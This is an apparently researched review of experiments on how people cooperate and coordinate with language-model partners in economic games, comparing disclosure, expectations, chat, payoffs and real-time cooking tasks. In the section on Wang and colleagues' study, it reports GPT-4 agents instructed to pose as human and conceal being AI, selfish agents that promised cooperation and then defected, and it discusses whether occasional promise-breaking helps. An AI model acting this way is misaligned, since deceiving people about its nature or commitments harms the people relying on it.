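The penalty disappeared when delegation to ChatGPT was hidden. Dvorak and colleagues summarised all the decisions in an index of how much they added to the players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 for decisions towards a person, 0.65 for decisions towards ChatGPT when it took over at random, and 0.71 when participants did not know which they were facing.

Participants treated a partner who might be a machine as though it were a person, even though they expected others to delegate. Supported participants delegated in 41 per cent of decisions. If participants had weighted the human and machine cases by that frequency, the index would have been about 0.67.

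People also delegated slightly more often when they could hide it (41 per cent of decisions) than when they could not (38 per cent). They may have expected others to react worse to open delegation, which they also rated as slightly less appropriate. The 647 judges could not reliably identify ChatGPT's decisions in four of the five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the model always cooperated, they were right 56 per cent of the time. Judges identified the model more often from its written justifications, because these tended to use technical language.

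This creates a conflict between transparency and cooperation. People have an interest in knowing whether a person or an AI is deciding on the other side, and the European Union's AI Act requires some transparency about AI-generated content. But in this experiment that knowledge made people less cooperative, and a person who delegates openly bears part of the resulting loss. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had found the same conflict with bots in 2019. Dvorak and colleagues argue that disclosure rules need support from measures that raise public trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

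People who don't know which partners are machines can't learn how machines behave, a drawback of secrecy that can't be seen in a one-shot game. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied this in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, using small online societies with 675 participants in all. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returned whatever amount they had decided on. Before choosing, the selector could ask each candidate a question. In the mixed societies, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no instructions about strategy.

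In the first study, the bots returned about 19 points on average, while the human candidates playing alongside them returned about 11. The bots' messages were also more than twice as long, which might have revealed that they were bots. Yet selectors who did not know that bots were present chose people and bots about equally often. They expected much less from the bots than the bots returned. By the last round, they also overestimated human candidates' returns by about four points, apparently because they attributed the bots' generosity to people. Selectors missed the most profitable option in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent in societies without bots.

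In a second study, Jiang and colleagues labelled every candidate as human or bot for some of the groups. At first the labels put bots at a disadvantage, and selectors who invested chose a person 59 per cent of the time in the first two rounds. As selectors learned, this fell to 42 per cent in the last five of the ten rounds. On average, selectors fell 2.7 points short of the best available result with labels and 3.9 points short without them.

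So disclosure first hurt the bots and then helped them, and it helped the selectors too. This is compatible with the ChatGPT result because the two experiments measure different things. A selector only has to predict who will return the most and doesn't need to be kind. The bots also happened to be more generous than the people. If they had been stingier, selectors would have correctly learned from the same labels to avoid them.

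### What do people expect of a model?

The learning in this experiment suggests that part of the penalty reflects what people expect. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes measured expectations more directly with a guessing game, run in a laboratory with 72 students in April 2024. Three players each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average won £3.

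The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed about 67, and guessing higher makes no sense. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed about 44. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, the only choice left is zero. Real players usually stop after a few steps.

The students' average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The share who chose zero was 4 per cent against students and 15 per cent against the models. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six explained that a model could work out the answer. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize. This is surprising because cooperation cannot increase the total payoff in this game.

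Both models chose 50, so the students had greatly overrated them. The mistake did not hurt the students' results, because any guess below 50 beat two opponents who guessed 50.

The order of the tasks weakens the result. Everyone played against people first, so some students may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the very first task. Without that session, the average gap shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros is more robust, but it is no longer conclusive either.

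Believing that a language model reasons well could lower people's cooperation with it as easily as doubting its good will. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, someone who expects the model to consider only its own payoff should expect it to defect.

### Repeated play with GPT

*Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2024) had people play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a model. The second player could see the first player's move. The instructions were neutral, spoke of a joint enemy or described the players as competing. The researchers first had OpenAI's GPT models play copies of themselves, then ran 304 pairs in a Cologne laboratory, with GPT moving first and a person second.

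With neutral instructions, two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated in 97 per cent of moves, and two copies of GPT-4 in 99.5 per cent. Cooperation fell sharply when people played against GPT. Under the same instructions, 41 per cent of the human players defected in the first round, although GPT usually opened by cooperating. GPT then retaliated. People who defected in the first round earned 102 points on average, while those who cooperated earned 169. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned them 200. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but many people seem not to have expected a machine to retaliate.

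GPT also cooperated less with people than with copies of itself, even after Engel and colleagues took account of how the opponent had played in earlier rounds. They describe the result as mutual distrust. Telling GPT-4 that it was competing cut cooperation between its copies to 41 per cent, but the wording had no significant effect on people who played with GPT. A researcher who had run only the games between models would therefore have misjudged both the level of cooperation between people and GPT and how much it depends on the instructions.

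It is less clear whether this experiment shows a machine penalty, because no people played one another in it. The closest benchmark is an experiment that Engel and Rand published in 2014, in which people played a single round. With neutral instructions, first-round cooperation was 59 per cent with GPT and 74 per cent among people. With the competitive wording, it was 56 per cent with GPT and 57 per cent among people. The apparent penalty is large only with neutral instructions, and the different number of rounds could account for some of it.

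### Low expectations, inequality or guilt?

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect less of it, care less about sharing equally with it, or feel less guilt about taking advantage of it. The games in the ChatGPT experiment help tell these reasons apart because not every reason can apply in every game.

In the coordination game, the players want the same thing, so neither can exploit the other or take a larger share. In the stag hunt, cooperating was the better choice for anyone who thought the other side was at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The declines of nine and six percentage points in these games are therefore hard to explain unless participants expected less cooperation from AI or were less sure of it. Participants also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people, at 2.08 and 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4.

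These expectations were partly right. ChatGPT rarely named the most popular planet and returned little in the trust game, but it always cooperated in the stag hunt, where people were wrong to doubt it. Some of what researchers call a penalty is therefore sensible caution towards a poor partner, and people might not show it towards a better model.

In the trust game, people returned about 8 per cent less money when ChatGPT had decided to trust them on the other person's behalf, although the money went to a person either way. Expectations cannot explain this difference, because participants chose how much to return for the case in which the other side had already trusted them, so they had nothing left to predict. This suggests that they cared less about the other side's share. In the questionnaire, participants also said that equality mattered less to them when AI decided for the other person.

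The earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues suggests how much this concern depends on whether a person receives the money. From participants' choices, they estimated that someone who was ahead would give up about 53p to make another person £1 better off, 31p if the other side was a machine whose earnings went to a person, and almost nothing if the machine's earnings went to no one. If the same holds for language models, the penalty should be much larger for a model whose earnings go to no one than for one that represents a client.

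The evidence on guilt is less direct. Dvorak and colleagues did not measure it, and the studies that did mostly predate language models. People may prefer to believe that exploiting a machine harms no one. In the version of von Schenk's experiment that gave no information about the machine's earnings, 42 per cent of participants said afterwards that nobody received the money, compared with 18 per cent of people who only read the instructions and had no selfish choices to justify. But guilt and concern for equality predict much the same behaviour in these games, so separating them would take a different experiment.

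Of the three explanations, lower expectations have the best support in experiments with language models, and weaker concern for equality is a second, probably smaller cause. The distinction matters in practice because expectations can change with experience, as they did among Jiang's selectors, but a selfish player who learns that a model is reliably generous has no reason to be generous in return. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that people often defected against an AI that had opened by cooperating, which looks more like exploitation than distrust. It proposes asking people how they think an AI partner will play, then testing how much those beliefs affect their choices.

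## Does conversation close the gap?

In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, participants cooperated less with ChatGPT, but they could not exchange messages with it. If they held back mainly because they expected little of a machine, a few messages might have changed their minds. Crandall's learning program got far more cooperation once it could send messages from a fixed list. A language model can also propose a deal, answer an objection and say what it will do if the other side cheats.

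Conversation often makes a difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even though it binds nobody and so in theory should have no effect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2010 review by Balliet as evidence that communication is one of the strongest influences on cooperation between people. Their experiment and a larger one from China test whether it also increases cooperation when one speaker is a language model.

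### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reported an experiment with 1,152 students at five Chinese universities. The final version, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, appeared in *National Science Review* in April 2026. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each time, so nobody could reward or punish a partner later. Before each choice, both players sent two short messages. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 10.

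Some students played only with other students. The rest played with GPT-4 agents, and each of them met only one type of agent. The cooperative agent was prompted to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, the selfish agent to consider only its own payoff, and the fair agent to consider both sides but put itself somewhat ahead.

All the agents had to reason through the possible outcomes, pick the best pair of moves for someone of their character and write a message to persuade their partner. They were not told which move to make, but they were built specifically to negotiate, so they differed from the GPT-4 an ordinary user would have encountered.

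Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that a partner might be either. In both cases the agents had instructions to sound human and not to reveal that they were AI. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between students' cooperation with each type of agent and cooperation in human pairs.

| Partner | Students knew what the partner was | Students did not know |
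|---|---|---|
| **Fair agent** | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| **Cooperative agent** | −0.52 | −0.19 |
| **Selfish agent** | −0.97 | −0.46 |

The poor result for selfish agents is easy to understand, since they usually agreed to cooperate and then defected. Low expectations cannot explain the result for cooperative agents, because these agents consistently kept their promises and students saw the outcome after every round. In the final survey, students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than people rated one another, and rated their messages as clearer and more courteous than the fair agents' messages.

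However, a student who had learned that these agents always cooperated could earn 80 points instead of 70 by defecting, at no risk. Students in this group also disagreed about what their fellow students were doing. Some guessed that most were cooperating in return, and others guessed that most were exploiting the agents. Good conversation worked when the agent might also refuse to cooperate, but it was not enough on its own.

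### Did fair agents really close the gap?

Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcome the machine penalty. Their data are compatible with that conclusion but don't prove it. A non-significant difference is one that chance alone could easily have produced, but a modest real difference can also be non-significant if the sample is too small.

With 144 students in each group, a standard calculation puts the true difference between about 0.34 standard deviations less cooperation with fair agents and 0.12 more. The true range is probably a little wider, because students in human pairs influenced one another. Dvorak and colleagues found a drop in cooperation of about 0.14 standard deviations in their prisoner's dilemma, and a drop of similar size would probably fit these data too. The two measures aren't quite the same, though, because an average over ten rounds varies less from person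 to person than a single decision does.

To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers need to set a limit in advance, below which a difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole range of plausible differences lies within it. A margin of error of 0.1 either way would have taken about 770 students per group.

Students also broke their promises to fair agents more often than students in human pairs broke theirs, which is direct evidence that they didn't treat the agents exactly like people. The difference would be about 11 percentage points if both rates were near one half, and smaller if they were near 0 or 100%. But students and fair agents agreed to cooperate more often than human pairs did, which may have offset the broken promises and produced the same overall rate of cooperation.

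For a bonus, students guessed how often the other students in their group had cooperated. Those who played with fair agents guessed 0.65 standard deviations higher than those in human pairs, but they did not cooperate more. Wang and colleagues found that, among students who had made similar guesses, those playing with people cooperated at least as much as those playing with agents. The messages seem to have raised expectations above the level in human pairs but left some reluctance to cooperate with agents.

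### Should an agent break promises?

Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents benefited from breaking some of their promises. They plotted each student's cooperation against the share of promises broken by the agents that student met. Cooperation rises at first, peaks when agents break about 18 per cent of their promises (according to the published coefficients), and then falls steeply.

This curve is a poor basis for designing an agent, because the researchers randomly assigned students to a type of agent, not to a rate of promise-breaking. Agents that never broke a promise were mostly cooperative, and those that constantly broke promises were mostly selfish. The curve therefore largely repeats the comparison between the three types, which also differed in their goals and messages.

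The student could also influence the agent. Expert readers judged that fair agents broke agreements mainly because they feared betrayal or an unequal result, and something the student wrote may have prompted that fear. The journal version states that the findings are correlational. A causal test would keep one agent's character and messages the same and randomly assign how often it breaks promises.

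Alternatively, students may cooperate with a partner that might not cooperate unconditionally, whether or not it ever lies. Such an agent could openly say that it will cooperate only with people who do the same. GPT-5.2 did something close to this in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment.

### Repeated play with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos studied repeated play between the same two players. Their participants played seven matches, each with a new person or with a copy of GPT-5.2 that had no memory of earlier matches. Each match had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so matches lasted five rounds on average. Participants knew when they were facing an AI. The October 2026 version of the paper covers 234 people in four treatments.

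| Partner and opportunity to chat | Cooperation in all rounds | In the last three matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each match | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| A person, chat before every round | 76% | 80% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. The payoffs partly explain why the first chat had such a large effect.

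In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 37 points (the temptation payoff, T), while the cooperator earned 0 (the "sucker's payoff", S). Each player earned 30 points for mutual cooperation (the reward, R) and 17 for mutual defection (the punishment, P). After each round, the game continued with probability δ = 0.8.

Suppose the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for the rest of the match, a strategy known as grim trigger. A player who always cooperates can expect

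R / (1 − δ) = 30 / 0.2 = 150 points.

A player who defects from the start gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff from then on:

T + δP / (1 − δ) = 37 + (0.8 × 17) / 0.2 = 37 + 68 = 105 points.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 7 / 20 = 0.35.

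The actual chance of another round was far above this threshold. The Lancaster laboratory paid 8p a point, so cooperating was worth £3.60 more per match, though only one randomly chosen match counted for payment.

The partner may not be a grim-trigger player. Against someone who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then defects can expect 68 points, compared with 85 for defecting throughout. If these are the only two possible partners, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the chance of a grim-trigger partner is at least 17/62, or about 27 per cent. Cooperation can therefore make sense without complete trust in the AI, but a player who thinks the chance is lower than that should defect.

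GPT-5.2 started nearly every match by cooperating and then mostly copied the other player's last move. Without chat, participants had to discover this for themselves, and about half of their moves were defections. With chat, GPT stated a recognisable rule for its later moves in 98 per cent of the conversations before a match, most often tit-for-tat. People stated such a rule in only 21 per cent. GPT generally followed the rule it had stated, which left little to discuss in later rounds. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, by contrast, human pairs cooperated about 11 percentage points more when they could talk before every round instead of just once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the extra conversations to repair agreements after somebody has defected.

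### How people played against each partner

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated what share of participants followed each of six strategies, including unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They looked for the shares that best accounted for the observed moves, allowing for occasional mistakes. When participants could chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy towards a person, and unconditional cooperation was the most common towards the AI.

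This suggests that people were more forgiving of the machine, but the strategies are hard to tell apart when both players keep cooperating. If neither player ever defects, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves. The strategies differ only after a defection, and GPT rarely defected first. Some of the "unconditional" cooperators may therefore have been people who would have retaliated if the AI had defected. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that high cooperation limits how sharply they can separate the strategies.

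The researchers' results on promises and threats mainly show that GPT kept its promises more reliably than it carried out its threats. They report that players almost always kept promises to cooperate if the other side did, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish defection. These figures combine people's messages with GPT's, and GPT made most of the promises and threats. In the treatment with chat before every round, it made conditional promises in 60 per cent of its turns and threats in 64 per cent, compared with 1.2 and 1.6 per cent for people. In human pairs, the researchers' coding found no threats at all. Their conclusion that people feel bound by promises even to a machine therefore needs more caution than they give it.

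### How a new comparison group reversed the conclusion

An earlier version of the same paper, from March 2026, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Anwar and Georgalos had no human pairs of their own at that point, so they compared the 126 people who had chatted with GPT-5.2 with human pairs from data that Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler had published in 2024. The human pairs ended up cooperating almost all the time, while cooperation with the AI levelled off at about 82 per cent. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people cooperate with AI but don't develop the trust in it that they develop in one another.

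For the October version, the researchers added people who played GPT without chat and human pairs who chatted before every round.

| Treatments with chat before every round | March 2026 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the human pairs | Dvorak and Fehrler's data | New sessions |
| Cooperation with the AI, last three matches | 82% | 83% |
| Cooperation in human pairs, last three matches | 99% | 80% |
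| Main strategy towards the AI | No clear favourite in late matches | Unconditional cooperation |
| Main strategy towards a person | Unconditional cooperation in late matches | Tit-for-tat |

Cooperation with the AI hardly changed between the versions, but cooperation between human pairs, the benchmark, fell by 19 percentage points. Cooperation with the AI went from about 17 points below the benchmark to 3 points above it. The claim about trust had depended on how well one particular set of human pairs happened to cooperate.

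The October version also reveals a problem with the old comparison. In Dvorak and Fehrler's game, the computer registered each move incorrectly one time in ten, and the payoffs followed the registered move. The game with GPT had no such errors. The errors made cooperation riskier, so they should have reduced it in Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs. They cannot explain why those pairs did better than the new ones, though differences between the participants might. The two groups of people, playing similar games, differed by far more than the seven-point loss that Dvorak and colleagues had found with ChatGPT.

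The revision also changed the findings about what people wrote. According to the March version, people sent the AI fewer emotional and social messages than they sent one another. In the October version, which has new human pairs and a new coding method, social content appears in 19 per cent of people's turns with the AI and 9 per cent of their turns with another person. The researchers had used language models to classify the messages for the March version. For the October version, they wrote explicit rules and checked the results against their own coding of a sample.

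The new comparison is better than the old one, but the two groups still differed in more than whether their partner was GPT or a person. The people who chatted with GPT played in Lancaster, and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Participants also had 120 seconds for each conversation with GPT, compared with 40 seconds for each conversation with another person. The extra time to reach an agreement could easily have affected the results.

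The results are also imprecise. Over all rounds, people cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with the AI, with a plausible range of about zero to 17 points. In the last three matches, when players had more experience, they cooperated 3 points more with the AI, with a plausible range from 7 points less to 13 points more. A loss of cooperation as large as the one in the ChatGPT experiment is therefore unlikely over the whole session but still possible among experienced players.

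A more basic difficulty is that the experiment doesn't show there was a gap for conversation to close, because no human pairs played without chat. The only available cooperation rate for such pairs, 26 per cent, comes from Dvorak and Fehrler's noisier game and is well below the 49 per cent for silent play with GPT. The experiment does show that conversation greatly increased cooperation with GPT, and that people who could talk cooperated with GPT at least about as much as with a person.

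### Talk in one-shot games, and labels without talk

According to *Playing Against the Machine*, Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) showed that communication increases cooperation with language models even in one-shot games, where partners never meet again. The effect therefore doesn't depend on fear of later retaliation. But if conversation helps human pairs just as much, the gap between human–human and human–AI cooperation remains. The title of Niszczota and colleagues' paper also refers to high cooperation with models "following human interaction", which suggests that experimenters should pay attention to the order in which participants meet people and machines.

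In a much smaller experiment, *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had 30 young adults play three prisoner's dilemmas of 50 rounds each, under rules that forbade communication. This is a different team from the one that studied selectors choosing between people and bots. Participants believed they were facing a person in one game, a rule-based program in another and a language model in the third, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves in all three. A researcher sat in a glass room, relayed the moves and pretended to be the human opponent.

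Participants cooperated in 54 per cent of rounds with the supposed human and about 48 per cent with either kind of AI. Because the same model was behind every label, this gap of about 6 percentage points must come mainly from what participants believed about their partner, although GPT's moves also depended on how they played. The gap is close to the loss that Dvorak and colleagues found in a single round, so playing fifty rounds with the same partner evidently didn't remove the label's effect.

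With so few participants, the true effect of the label could be as small as 1 point or as large as 12. The averages also combine very different results for the 15 men and the 15 women. Men cooperated least with the supposed rule-based program (42 per cent), while women cooperated more with it (53 per cent) than with the supposed language model. Groups of 15 are too small to support general claims about men and women, but the pattern suggests that another sample might produce a different average.

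In interviews, one participant justified defecting on the rule-based program by saying that "it cannot actually obtain money". Others were more careful with the supposed language model, because they thought it might learn from their behaviour and remember them as a traitor. Some of them were angry when it defected. In the questionnaire, 83 per cent said they condemned a betrayal by the language model more than one by the rule-based program. People evidently think of a language model differently from machines in general, even though on average they cooperated almost equally with the language model and the rule-based program.

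### Why did one-shot games without talk show a loss?

The most obvious difference between the experiments that found a clear loss and those that didn't is whether players could talk, but there are others. In the table below, "temptation" (T − R) is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and "risk" (P − S) is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too.

| Experiment | Temptation | Risk | Talk | Same partner again | Cooperation with AI compared with people |
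|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | 3 | 2 | No | No | 7 points lower |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2 | 1 | No | Yes | 6 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues, fair agents | 10 | 30 | Yes | No | No significant difference |
| Anwar and Georgalos | 7 | 17 | Yes | Yes | 8 points higher, borderline significance |

In both experiments with conversation, the risk was more than twice as large as the temptation. Players in such games have much more to lose from a partner's betrayal than to gain from exploiting a partner, so a convincing promise removes most of the reason to defect. In the two experiments without conversation, the temptation was larger than the risk, so even someone who fully trusted the machine had a good reason to defect. Talking might therefore have helped less in those games. Nobody can tell from these four experiments how much of the difference comes from conversation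 and how much from the payoffs.

Meeting the same partner again is a weaker explanation. It gave people a selfish reason to cooperate with GPT-5.2, but Wang's students cooperated with fair agents at close to the human rate without one. Participants in the 50-round games could expect retaliation and still treated the supposed machines worse.

Experience may matter more. Dvorak's participants didn't learn how earlier games had gone, so they could rely only on their prior opinion of ChatGPT. Wang's students saw the result of every round and could learn how each type of agent behaved. This experience probably supported the promises when the agents were fair, but it showed students that they could safely defect against cooperative agents.

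The side-by-side decisions in Dvorak's experiment may also have exaggerated the loss. Jiang's participants could compare partners too, since they played against all three labels in turn. In the experiments with conversation, each participant met only one kind of partner. But comparison can't be the whole explanation, because Wang's students cooperated much less with cooperative agents even though they couldn't compare partners directly.

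The results with conversation are more surprising because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 played on nobody's behalf, whereas ChatGPT represented a real person in Dvorak's experiment. Von Schenk's results suggest that playing for nobody should have made the loss larger. A model that talks on behalf of a real client might therefore do even better, unless people suspect that the client is using it to gain an advantage over them.

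## Can people and language models coordinate?

In a coordination game, a player who can predict the other's move knows how to respond, although players who prefer different matches may each hold out for their own. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to defect even when they can predict the other's move perfectly. Generosity towards a machine therefore matters less in coordination games, where success depends on whether each side can work out how the other plays and then acts on it.

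In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) first had models play one another and then had 195 people play against GPT-4. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But few other studies have put people and a language model into a coordination game in which each side has its own payoff.

### Six families of games

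In the games between models, two players each chose between two moves in each of ten rounds, and the models knew the payoffs. Akata and colleagues sorted the games into six families. They scored each model by dividing the points it earned by the points it would have earned if both players had always made the moves that were best for that model.

| Family | What the players face | Games | GPT-4's score |
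|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both | 324 | 0.992 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 63 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing correctly | 171 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | No outcome is stable, so play can go round in circles | 162 | 0.806 |
| Biased | Both gain by matching, but they prefer different matches | 396 | 0.798 |
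| Second-best | Both do better by settling for their second-best outcome | 108 | 0.763 |

GPT-4 had the best overall score of the five models (0.854), and Meta's Llama 2 had the worst (0.697). The total of 1,224 games seems to be left over from the 2023 preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, which covered only three models. If each model plays every model, including itself, in both positions of 136 games, three models produce 1,224 games and five produce 3,400.

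Akata and colleagues conclude that models do well in games where self-interest is rewarded and poorly in games where they have to coordinate. The scores alone are weak evidence for this, because a perfect score is harder to reach in some families of games than in others. In their example of a second-best game, the sensible outcome gives each player 3 points out of a possible 4. Two players who reached that outcome every time would each score 0.75, slightly less than GPT-4 did.

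### Taking turns

Better evidence comes from the Battle of the Sexes, a game in the biased family. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet.

| Battle of the Sexes | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns. Each player then gets 10 points in half the rounds and 7 in the other half, an average of 8.5. Akata and colleagues wrote a script that took turns, starting with the option GPT-4 preferred, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round. The two matched only half the time, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round and the script averaged 3.5.

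Stubbornness can work in this game if the other player gives in. A partner who stops taking turns and always yields gets 7 points a round instead of 3.5, and the stubborn player gets 10. But two stubborn players get nothing. GPT-4 did badly because its partner kept alternating and GPT-4 never adapted.

GPT-4 still didn't alternate when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the currency and the cover story. When they gradually shifted the payoffs towards the other option, it switched to choosing that option every time.

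When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards. When it made predictions as an outside observer of the same game, it did so from the third. The researchers therefore tried a prompt that made GPT-4 predict the other player's move and then use that prediction to choose its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 alternated from the fifth round.

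A correct prediction doesn't have the same effect in a prisoner's dilemma. In this version, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got none. After a script defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the script cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the script would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which gave it the most points. It became more forgiving only when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

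### People against GPT-4

The 195 participants, recruited online, each played ten rounds of both games. Some played against ordinary GPT-4 in both, and the others played against the version of GPT-4 that predicted first. The researchers told everyone that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent, and asked after each game which they thought it was.

The table shows the estimated effect of the prediction-first prompt, with 95% confidence intervals. The two rows use different scales.

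| Effect of predicting first | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' average score | 0.74 (0.32 to 1.15) | 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51) |
| Successful coordination or mutual cooperation | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.51) | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |

In the Battle of the Sexes, the prompt improved both coordination and scores, as the payoffs would suggest, since every extra match gives each player at least 7 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, it slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not clearly change scores. A participant gains 3 points when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection, but loses 2 when it replaces a round in which the participant defected while GPT-4 cooperated.

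Participants also mistook the prediction-first version for a person more often. The size of that effect is unclear because the article's estimate of 0.54 falls outside its reported interval of 0.05 to 0.42. Some participants may have played differently because they thought they were facing a person, and the experiment can't separate this from their response to the model's better play.

The experiment shows that one version of GPT-4 was easier to coordinate with than another, but not how either compares with a human partner, because no participant played against another person. Teo's review table nevertheless lists the result as "LLM worse than humans". The study's closest thing to a human benchmark is the alternating script, which represents a common human habit rather than the participants themselves.

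### Do newer models adapt to their partners?

GPT-4 had to answer with a single word or letter, without reasoning, unless the researchers prompted it to predict first. Many newer models reason before they answer, so they might not need that prompt. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) tested models much newer than GPT-4, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the card game The Mind.

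Two players each hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must together play them all in ascending order. They can't see each other's cards or communicate, and there are no turns, so their only clue is how long the other player waits. If the last card was a 10 and nobody has moved for a while, the other player probably doesn't hold an 11. Each player starts with one card at the first level and ten at the last.

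The 150 human participants and the models all played with scripted partners. One type of script waited in proportion to the gap between its lowest card and the last one played. At half a second per number, it would wait ten seconds after a 10 before playing a 30. Another type used the other player's silence to estimate the probability that it held the lower card, and played once that probability reached 85 per cent. Some versions also adjusted their speed to the other player's. A fifth script played at random.

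Of the scripts compared, both people and the leading models played most like the one that treated silence as evidence. The best models succeeded at least as often as people, but people adapted more to their partner as the game went on, and none of the models seemed to adapt efficiently. The models' play also depended on how the prompt represented time.

Yang and colleagues gave people and models the same scripted partners. They did not pair people with one another, because it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom when both players can change, and they did not pair people with models either. Using the same partners makes people and models easier to compare, but leaves open how well a person and a model would do together. The person might have to do most of the adjusting. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) points to a similar difficulty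 in larger groups, whose members' numbers must add up to a hidden target. The models' choices were more erratic than people's and more biased towards change.

### Cooking with a language model

To study people working with a model in real time, researchers often use versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They chop, cook and serve orders before time runs out, and they can get in each other's way. The cooks have the same goal, so they have nothing to bargain over, but each needs to anticipate what the other will do next.

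The first obstacle was that large language models responded too slowly for real-time play. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built an agent for a cooking game that combined OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which interpreted messages and replied, with a smaller, faster model that chose tasks and a script that moved the cook. Sixty volunteers, 15 in each of four kitchens, played with this agent and with two other versions, one without GPT-3.5 and one without the faster model. Teams averaged about 116 points with the full agent, 81 without GPT-3.5 and 69 without the faster model. No volunteers played with each other, so these scores can't be compared with those of all-human teams.

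The volunteers could speak or type to the agent, and it could answer. Liu and colleagues did not test a silent version of the full agent, so the effect of conversation is unknown. Much of the conversation consisted of instructions such as "Chop 3 tomatoes", and following instructions is help rather than coordination. *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) criticises a similar layered agent because it follows instructions but neither adapts on its own initiative nor gives the person instructions. Liu's best test of coordination is the kitchen with a barrier between the cooks, where neither can complete an order alone. Teams with the full agent scored 100 there, and teams without the slow model scored 58.

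*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of communication by assigning participants to four groups that differed in who could send messages. The study analysed data from 68 of the 80 people recruited. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Each participant played three games with a version that regularly inferred the person's habits and plans, and three with a version that did not. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others think and intend "theory of mind". The table shows the average of participants' best scores.

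| Who could send messages | Agent that did not infer the person's plans | Agent that did |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 164 | 165 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |

The silent teams scored highest and the teams with two-way messages scored lowest, with a gap of about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, by contrast, a single chat greatly increased cooperation. A promise is useful when a partner might defect, but these cooks already shared a goal and could see all of each other's moves. Messages also took time, because participants moved with the keyboard and had to use the mouse to send one of 11 set phrases. Most sent less than one message per game. A voice channel might have been faster.

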